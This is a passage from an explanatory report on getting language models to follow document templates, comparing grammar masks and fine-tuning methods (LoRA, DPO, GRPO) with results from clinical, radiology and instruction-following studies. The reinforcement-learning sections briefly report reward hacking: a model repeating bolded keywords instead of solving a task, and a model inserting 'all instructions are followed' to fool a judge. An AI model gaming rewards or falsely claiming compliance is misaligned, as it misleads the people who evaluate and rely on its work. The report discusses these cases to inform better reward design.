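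Geng and colleagues tested six masking tools on about 10,000 real schemas. They counted a schema as covered if the tool accepted it and the resulting output was valid. For simple schemas that describe calls to software functions, coverage ranged from 86% to 96%. For schemas with 100 to 500 fields, the best tool, Guidance, covered 41%. OpenAI's tool covered 9% because it rejected almost all the other schemas, but its outputs for the ones it accepted were all valid. The open tools ran with a very small Llama model, so the comparison with OpenAI's tool is rough.

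A tool can be over-constrained, blocking text that the schema permits, or under-constrained, letting forbidden text through. Over-constraint could explain Ray's calendar result. On an official set of tests covering 45 categories of JSON Schema features, XGrammar let some forbidden text through in 38 categories and Guidance in one. Outlines more often failed with an error before generation began.

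When a tool reports an error, the institution at least knows that it has no protection. If the tool silently ignores the pattern for a date, nobody may notice until a court or another program rejects a document. An ordinary validator, run on the finished text, will detect this. The tests date from early 2025 and the tools have changed since, so a team should try its own schema with deliberately invalid examples. The contact note needs only a few fields and one closed list, which most tools should handle.

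### Which of the eight rules a grammar can enforce

| Rule | What a grammar can enforce | What it can't enforce |
|---|---|---|
| R1, five headings in order | All of it | Nothing left over |
| R2, one of four outcomes | The exact wording | The right choice |
| R3, date format | The format of a date in its own field | Dates written as words in free text, or a swapped day and month |
| R4, no bullet points | A ban on list marks at the start of a line | Lists in some other form |
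| R5, attribute every fact | The presence of a source, if each statement has its own field | The right source |
| R6, no interpretation outside "Analysis" | Almost nothing | The difference between an observation and a view |
| R7, "Not discussed" | A section that is never empty | Whether the jottings cover the topic |
| R8, stop and notify | A permitted way to stop | Recognizing a disclosure or sending the message |

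The entry for R5 depends on a different design for the note, in which the schema would require a list of statements under "Home" instead of one block of text. Each statement would have a source chosen from "Amina Shah", "Dana Reid" and "Leo", and software would turn the list into sentences. The model could no longer leave a source out, but it could still attribute Shah's observation of the kitchen to Leo's mother. The sentences might also read stiffly and lose the connections between statements.

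A badly designed grammar can make R8 impossible to follow. If the grammar requires five headings and an outcome, the mask forces the model to finish the note even when the jottings contain "Leo says his uncle hit him on Sunday." The grammar therefore needs to allow an alternative to the note, such as the single line "Possible disclosure", which the software would treat as an instruction to notify Ruth Okafor. A screening call before drafting would also work. R2 needs a similar alternative, perhaps "No listed outcome fits", which the software would send to Shah instead of saving in the record.

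### Long documents

A mask works the same way on page 40 as on page 1. Exact rules already held up better than loose ones in long sessions, and a mask enforces them even if the model has stopped following the prompt. A mask can also prevent the early endings that left long documents missing most of their sections, because the software blocks the final token until every heading is in place. But it can't make the model write anything useful under those headings, as GPT-5.4 nano's placeholders show.

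Most of a document is free text, where the mask allows almost anything. In Leo's compliant note, the headings and the outcome phrase make up about one word in ten, and in a court report the share would be much smaller. In the earlier example of a 20-section report with 99% compliance per rule, a mask that guarantees R1, R4 and the wording of R2 leaves 100 of the 160 chances to break a rule, which raises the share of reports without a breach from 20% to 37%. Most reports would still break at least one of the remaining rules, which are the hardest to check.

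The effect on speed depends on the tool. In Geng and colleagues' tests with Llama 3.1 8B, generation took about 16 milliseconds per token without a mask. With a mask, Llama.cpp took 27 to 30 milliseconds and Outlines took 30 to 47. Guidance took only 6 to 9 because it inserts forced text, such as field names, without running the model. A court report has little forced text, so Guidance would speed it up much less. Outlines also took three to eight seconds to prepare a typical schema, which matters little for a long report if the template stays the same and the software can reuse the result.

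The guarantee holds only if the model reaches the end of the document. If a masked text hits a length limit first, it has a valid beginning but no ending. This may be why only 92.2% of the masked outputs in Lee and colleagues' tests, and 81.4% of the LaTeX ones, had a valid form. In Nguyen and colleagues' math test, 88.4% of one small model's masked JSON was readable.

A basic mask doesn't make a model leave a free-text field, so a repetitive passage under "Home" could use up the whole output limit. A maximum length for each field would force the model to move on, though it might cut the text off mid-sentence. If each section were generated in a separate call, with its own mask and limit, a repetitive passage would affect only that section, and the software could generate it again.

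## Fine-tuning a model on the conventions

Fine-tuning is further training on a domain's documents or on rewards for following its rules. It changes the model's own probabilities, as the training that set its default style did, so it can affect both whether the model writes "Further visit required" and whether it records who saw the clean kitchen. A mask can force only the first.

Many teams use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. If W is a table of weights with d rows and d columns, the tuned model uses

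> W′ = W + AB

where A has only r columns and B only r rows. Kamal, Oates and Wan (2025), in *Skin-SOAP*, set r to 8 in a system for dermatology notes. If d is 4,096, A and B together hold about 66,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. An institution can therefore store one large model and a small adapter for each of its templates.

### Three training objectives

Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of inputs and finished documents, such as jottings and compliant contact notes. Training lowers this loss, where x is the jottings and yₜ is token number t of the note:

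> loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Fine-tuning makes each token of the example more likely, given the jottings and the tokens before it. The training loss gives every token the same weight, so the few tokens of the outcome phrase contribute little to it when the note is long.

Preference training uses two documents for the same input, a compliant one (y⁺) and a non-compliant one (y⁻). A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It compares the probability p of each document under the model in training with its probability p₀ under the original model:

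> m(y) = log p(y | x) − log p₀(y | x)
>
> loss = −log σ(β × [m(y⁺) − m(y⁻)])

Here σ(z) is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β is a constant the team chooses. The loss falls as the gap between the two notes widens. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the bad note much less likely, even if the good one becomes no more likely.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own drafts, and checkers or judge models score them. Several of the studies below use a method called GRPO, which takes a group of drafts for the same input and gives each one an advantage:

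> advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model writes four notes from Amina Shah's jottings. One follows every rule and scores 1, and the other three score 0. The note that scored 1 gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58, so training makes its tokens more likely and theirs less likely. Nobody has to write an ideal note, but the quality of the result depends on the quality of the scoring.

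### What each objective can teach about the contact note

| Rules | Compliant notes | Pairs of notes | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, R3, R4 | The layout | Little that the examples don't teach | The layout, with a checker as scorer |
| R2 | The wording, and how often each outcome occurred | The right choice, if both notes use permitted phrases | The wording, unless a person supplies the right outcome |
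| R5 | Phrases such as "Ms Reid said" | The right source against a wrong one | Whatever a judge model accepts as a source |
| R6 | Where opinions usually go | An observation against an opinion | Whatever a judge model accepts as an observation |
| R7 | "Not discussed", if some jottings have gaps | "Not discussed" against an invented sentence | The same, if the judge has the jottings |
| R8 | Stopping, if someone writes examples | Stopping against a well-formed note | Stopping, if the software simulates the alert to Ruth Okafor |

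R8 needs special preparation with all three methods because a council's archive contains finished notes but not the drafts that workers abandoned to call a manager. A model trained only on the archive would learn that every set of jottings leads to a note.

Each method also lets the model learn shortcuts. In supervised training, a model can learn how often each outcome occurs instead of the reasons for it. If 70% of old notes end with "Further visit required", that phrase becomes a good guess whenever the jottings are unclear. Preference pairs can teach the model an accidental difference, such as length, if the compliant notes are usually longer.

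Rewards are the easiest to exploit. A note with "No further action" under "Outcome" and "Not discussed" under every other heading would pass the checkers for R1 to R4 and contain no unattributed facts or misplaced opinions. The reward has to include completeness to rule out such a note.

Something similar happened when Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, rewarded models for following rules that a program can check. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices, and also required certain keywords, a minimum length and highlighted sections. The model printed the keywords in bold over and over and never solved the problem. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) warns that benchmarks that score only rule-following can rate such answers highly.

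Judge models can be misled too. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model in training added lines such as "all instructions are followed", which led the judge to pass its answers. Adding two rubric items, one against self-evaluation and one against cut-off endings, fixed the problem in the paper's experiments.

### Clinical notes: more complete, but not always better supported

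*ASCRIBE* (Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues, 2026) compares small tuned models with prompted frontier models on Thai SOAP notes. The small model, Gemma-4-E4B, was trained on either 300 real outpatient visits or 295 synthetic ones. In the ASCRIBE method, a model lists single facts from the conversation, each with the words that support it and one of six levels of clinical importance, and then writes the note. Training rewards the model on the facts, their importance, the SOAP format, completeness and support in the transcript.

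The table shows results for 50 test visits. "Supported" is the share of a note's statements that the transcript backs up, and "complete" is the share of reference facts that the note contains. Judge models estimated both. The last column measures overlap with the physician's wording, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model and method | Supported | Complete | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, ASCRIBE prompt | 95.2% | 59.6% | 0.30 |
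| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ASCRIBE prompt | 86.9% | 54.8% | 0.34 |
| Gemma, standard prompt | 84.7% | 38.4% | 0.32 |
| Gemma, supervised training on real visits | 75.1% | 46.6% | 0.34 |
| Gemma, reward for overlap | 86.8% | 33.9% | 0.35 |
| Gemma, ASCRIBE rewards, real visits | 87.1% | 62.1% | 0.28 |
| Gemma, ASCRIBE rewards, synthetic visits | 86.0% | 64.9% | 0.25 |

Supervised training made the notes more complete, but a quarter of their statements were unsupported. Larger models had written the example notes from the transcripts, so the small model may have learned to write equally full notes without becoming as good at finding the facts. Rewarding overlap with the physicians' notes had the opposite effect. The model could match the physicians' wording while leaving out more of the visit.

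The model trained with ASCRIBE rewards scored highest on completeness, but the reward included both completeness and support, so the tests partly measure what the model was trained to maximize. About one in eight of its statements still lacked support, compared with one in twenty for prompted GPT-5.4, which makes GPT-5.4 the better choice for a clinic whose strictest rule is to add nothing. The reward-trained model's wording was also the least like the physicians', which matters if a hospital wants notes in its house style.

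Real recordings may widen that gap. On a second set of visits, support with the ASCRIBE reward fell from between 85% and 90% to 72.7% when automatic speech recognition replaced the human transcripts. The reward-trained models generally lost more than the frontier models did. Kalavantavanich and colleagues gave no separate score for format, although it was one of the five rewards.

The dermatology system is weaker evidence. Kamal, Oates and Wan fine-tuned Llama 3.2 Vision to write SOAP notes from a photograph of a skin lesion and a short description. Before fine-tuning, the same model wrote the training notes with help from passages on medical websites. A shorter paper on the system, *Towards Scalable SOAP Note Generation* (2025), reports results comparable to those of GPT-4o, Claude and Janus Pro. But the comparison with expert notes covers three lesions and one dermatologist, and the judge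 model that gave the system 20 out of 20 has only 3.8 billion parameters.

One measure also scored the system's notes well above the dermatologist's. It compares a note with the input description, so a note scores higher if it repeats that description. According to the paper, the content of the "Plan" section was not in the input and came entirely from the model. A clinical note must not contain a plan that no clinician made, even under the right heading.

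*MedXIAOHE* (2026), a report from ByteDance's medical AI team, describes training a model to follow several rules at once. The team broke medical tasks into instructions with a single requirement each, then sampled combinations that don't conflict. It also started from good clinical answers and inferred instructions that they would satisfy. This avoids a common flaw in synthetic training data, where the answer doesn't quite follow the instruction. Some of the training examples include reasoning that explicitly checks each rule.

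The finished model scored 63.75 on MedMTbench, a medical instruction-following test, compared with 51.30 for GPT-5.2 Thinking. On a general test of following multiple rules, the two were almost level, at 78.7 and 78.6, and on a third test Gemini 3.0 Pro was ahead by five points. The model was also pretrained on about 640 billion tokens of largely medical data and then trained with reinforcement learning, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the combined instructions.

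Morse and colleagues, whose telehealth scribe drafts notes in sections, trained a small model to turn the scribe's account of the present illness into the version the clinician submitted. The model made the text 17% shorter, but a measure of its similarity in meaning to the submitted version fell by 5%. Training on clinicians' edits is an appealing way to learn unwritten preferences, but the company doesn't keep the transcripts, so the model can't distinguish a harmless cut from the loss of a symptom.

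### Radiology templates, legal drafting and house style

*Structuring Radiology Reports* (Moll, Fay and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of a template. The task was to rearrange free-text chest X-ray reports under fixed headings, with findings grouped under organ headings such as "Lungs and Airways" and the impression written as a numbered list. GPT-4 converted 182,962 reports for use as training examples, and five radiologists reviewed the 223 reports in the test set.

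A tuned model with 278 million parameters beat every prompted open model, including one with 70 billion. The tuned model wrote the section headings for findings and impression correctly in every test report. Another tuned model, with 7 billion parameters, got them wrong in 5% of reports, for example by writing them in capitals. Even a tuned model may therefore need a checker, or software that inserts the headings.

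In the five larger models that the team both prompted and tuned, tuning more than tripled findings scores but raised impression scores by less than 10%. Much of this difference comes from the scoring, which gave no credit to an organ section headed "Lungs" instead of "Lungs and Airways". This is a harsh way to measure medical accuracy, but a binding convention does require the exact heading.

The small fine-tuned model's advantage over prompted models shrank as the prompted models got larger. With instructions and two examples in the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 96% to 99% of the small model's scores on the two main measures. Moll and colleagues left GPT-4 out of the comparison because it had written the training examples. The study therefore doesn't show that a small tuned model beats a prompted frontier model, and the frontier models of 2026 might well match it.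 But the small model needs much less computing power. It took 2.1 hours to train on one graphics processor and about three seconds to process each report, and a hospital can run it without sending patient data elsewhere.

No comparable study of legal drafting seems to exist. *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026) leaves a comparison of prompted and fine-tuned models to future work. Fine-tuning has been tested on related legal tasks. In *Long-Document QA with Chain-of-Structured-Thought and Fine-Tuned SLMs* (2026), fine-tuned models with 3 and 7 billion parameters performed about as well as proprietary models on questions about long legal documents. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to translate legal text into a formal notation, and two of three training setups improved its score after one pass through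 the data. Neither result shows whether a fine-tuned model would use a defined term such as "Equipment" consistently in a lease.

For house style, the evidence favors fine-tuning, but it mostly measures how closely the output resembles a style, not whether it follows rules. Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, trained three small models, including GPT-4o mini, to answer in a conversational tone. Fine-tuning beat a system prompt, and as few as 100 examples produced a high share of conversational answers. They work for a company, Restack, and chose a tone for voice assistants, which is close to the style that models already have. *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection* (2026) likewise found that LoRA fitted the style of news headlines very closely. Its figures for prompting come from a different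 text, *Don Quixote*, so the two methods can't be compared fairly.

### Do gains carry over to new kinds of rule?

An institution could avoid training on its own template if general training in rule-following were enough. To test this, Pyatkin and colleagues trained models on the 25 rule types in IFEval and 29 new ones, then tested them on IFBench, a benchmark of 58 other checkable rule types. The table shows scores for Tülu 3 8B, an open model, with AlpacaEval as a measure of general answer quality.

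| Reward | IFEval (types in training) | IFBench (new types) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rule checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Rule checks and a quality score | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

Some of the gain clearly carried over to the new types, although the model still scored below 50 on them. In the third row, a second model scored how well each answer served the request, and that score raised or lowered the reward for drafts that passed a rule check. General quality almost recovered, but most of the gain on new rules disappeared. That result comes from 1,100 training steps, while the team's runs averaged about 2,000, so longer training might have helped.

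Variety in the training rules mattered. Training on prompts with up to five or six rules worked better than training on prompts with up to three, even though the test prompts have at most three. Scores fell when the numbers in the training rules came from a different range, such as 20 to 40 sentences instead of 1 to 20. Leaving out all length rules or all keyword rules also clearly lowered scores, but leaving out rules about upper and lower case had little effect.

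The team also compared DPO with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. Each DPO pair had one answer that followed every rule and one that broke at least one. Reinforcement learning scored 9 to 10 points higher on IFEval but only 1 to 3 points higher on IFBench, so much of its advantage was on familiar rules.

A program can check all these rules, so the results provide little evidence about R5 or R6. Such training can also be narrow. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), for example, more than 70% of the checkable rules in a sample of about 5,000 prompts required a certain word, a set number of paragraphs or a particular opening. The paper concludes that meaning and quality still need other rewards.

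*VerIF* (2025) combined checkers with a judge model and trained on five types of rule, including content and style. Scores rose on most types of IFEval rule, including some outside the training set, but not on rules about how an answer starts and ends. The full method scored 84.5 on IFEval, compared with 76.2 without the checkers and 74.7 without the judge, so the judge helped even though only programs score IFEval.

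### Rewards for long lists of rules

AdvancedIF comes closer to rules that require judgement. People wrote its 1,645 prompts and their rubrics, which cover tone and style as well as format. He et al. also had experts mark answers against each rubric item, then trained a judge model on their verdicts. The judge's agreement with people, measured by F1, rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as that of OpenAI's o3-mini.

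Training Llama 4 Maverick with this judge raised the share of AdvancedIF answers that satisfied every item from 51.4% to 58.1%. The largest gain, from 42.4% to 51.5%, was on rules in system prompts, where an institution would put its own rules. On MultiChallenge, a benchmark from another team, the gain was 2.9 points. This smaller gain may better indicate how much the training helps on other prompts, because one vendor, Surge AI, supplied the prompts for both AdvancedIF and the training.

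He and colleagues got their best result with a reward of 1 for following every rule and 0 otherwise. Giving credit for each rule followed scored 53.6%, though it did better than the all-or-nothing reward on rules from earlier turns of a conversation (64.4% against 56.4%). An all-or-nothing reward matches the way a court or hospital accepts documents, but it can fail with a long specification. If a model follows each of forty rules 90% of the time, independently, only 1.5% of its drafts will follow all forty, and about four in five groups of 16 drafts will not include one that does. Every draft in those groups earns 0, so each has an advantage of 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

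Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Experience is the Best Teacher*, address this by bringing a repair loop into training. They take the best failed draft, list the rubric items it missed and have the model revise it, then train on the originals and the best revision. Their reward is a weighted share of satisfied items:

> reward = (sum of the weights of satisfied items) / (sum of all weights)

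Weights let an institution set which rules matter most. With equal weights, a contact note that follows seven rules but breaks R8 by missing a disclosure of harm scores 7/8, or 88%. If R8 has a weight of 10 and the others have a weight of 1, the same note scores 7/17, or 41%.

Another approach is to train the reasoning that comes before the answer. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) found that ordinary models asked to think step by step often only paraphrase the instructions, which can make their answers worse. The paper's training method gives the top reward only when an answer follows every rule that applies, and it filters out shallow reasoning. Because the instructions include conditions and choices, the model has to work out which rules are active, as it would for R7 and R8. A model with 1.5 billion parameters gained 11.74%, matching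 one with 8 billion, and the paper also reports gains on unseen types of rule.

Developers already train their general models to follow checkable rules. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, has a stage with 14,000 prompts that each contain two to six such rules. An institution that rents a recent model therefore probably already gets some of the benefit, and its own training has to add the rules specific to its template.

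### What a model can lose

Training on one kind of document can damage a model's other abilities. *InstructReplay* (2026) fine-tuned three models on 9,600 short questions and answers. Their pass rates on IFEval then fell by 11 points for length rules and by at least 55 points for rules about structure or specific content. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the original models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340. The pass rates probably fell because the models learned to be brief and direct whatever the prompt asked for.

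That mismatch is extreme, and fine-tuning on contact notes would probably do less harm. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found that current methods cause low to moderate loss of earlier knowledge, with less loss in larger models. But it studied the broad training that developers do, rather than fine-tuning on a few hundred notes from a council.

*InstructReplay* reduces forgetting by mixing general assistant answers into the training data. *RAFT* (2026) attributes forgetting partly to training answers that are very different from how the model normally writes, and has the model restate them in its own style first. This suits training on facts, but if the model rewrote compliant notes in its default style, it would remove the features that the training should teach. Reinforcement learning avoids some of this conflict because the model learns from its own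 drafts.

It also helps to keep the rules in the prompt. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested its own method against forgetting and found that repeating the task's instructions improved rule-following and barely affected the math skill the model had learned.

### Old records and new templates

Supervised training reaches its lowest loss when the model's probabilities match the examples. If 30% of a council's old notes omit the source of a fact, and nothing in the jottings predicts which ones, a well-trained model will omit it about 30% of the time. More notes of the same quality won't lower that rate. Checkers can remove notes that break R1 to R4, but people have to review the rest for R5 and R6.

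A note can also follow every rule and still be a bad training example. If Shah wrote it partly from memory, it contains facts not in her jottings. Training on that pair teaches the model to add plausible details, which is the opposite of what R7 requires.

Changing a template causes a different problem. GuideBench gave models updated rules in the prompt, but a tuned model also has the old rule in its weights. If the council replaced "Further visit required" with "Visit again within 28 days", the model might keep writing the old phrase. It might also follow the new instruction less reliably if training had weakened its general rule-following, as in *InstructReplay*.

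Retraining an adapter may take only a few hours of computing, so most of the effort goes into producing new examples. A program can rename a heading in thousands of old notes, but it can't add the child's own wishes if a new rule requires them and nobody recorded them. A mask or a checker can enforce a new phrase until the adapter is retrained.

Fine-tuning is easiest to justify when the template is stable, there are many documents, and the data has to stay on site, as in a hospital's radiology department. It also shortens the instructions needed in each prompt, which matters more for a 37-page handbook than for Shah's eight rules. For her contact note, a prompt and a few checks would be a cheaper first step, and any remaining faults could then guide what to include in a training set.

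### Longer documents

Changing a model's default style through fine-tuning could be especially valuable in long documents. When Reani and colleagues prompted models to use an unusual style, the models drifted back towards their default over a long conversation. If fine-tuning had made the required style the default, this drift might do no harm. This is speculative, because the study used only prompts.

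ASCRIBE partly tests the effect of length. Conversations in its second test set averaged 703 words, compared with 328 in the team's private collection of outpatient visits, the source of the real visits used for training. The model trained on those visits did slightly better on the longer conversations, with 89.4% of statements supported and 64.0% of facts included. But the longer conversations came from a different source, and only the input was longer. The result can't show whether a model trained on half-page notes would still follow the rules on page 40 of a court report.

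The models in *InstructReplay* learned the length of their training answers as well as the content. A model trained on contact notes might therefore write a court report that is far too short. Drafting each section in a separate call would reduce this risk, since each section would be about as long as a training note.
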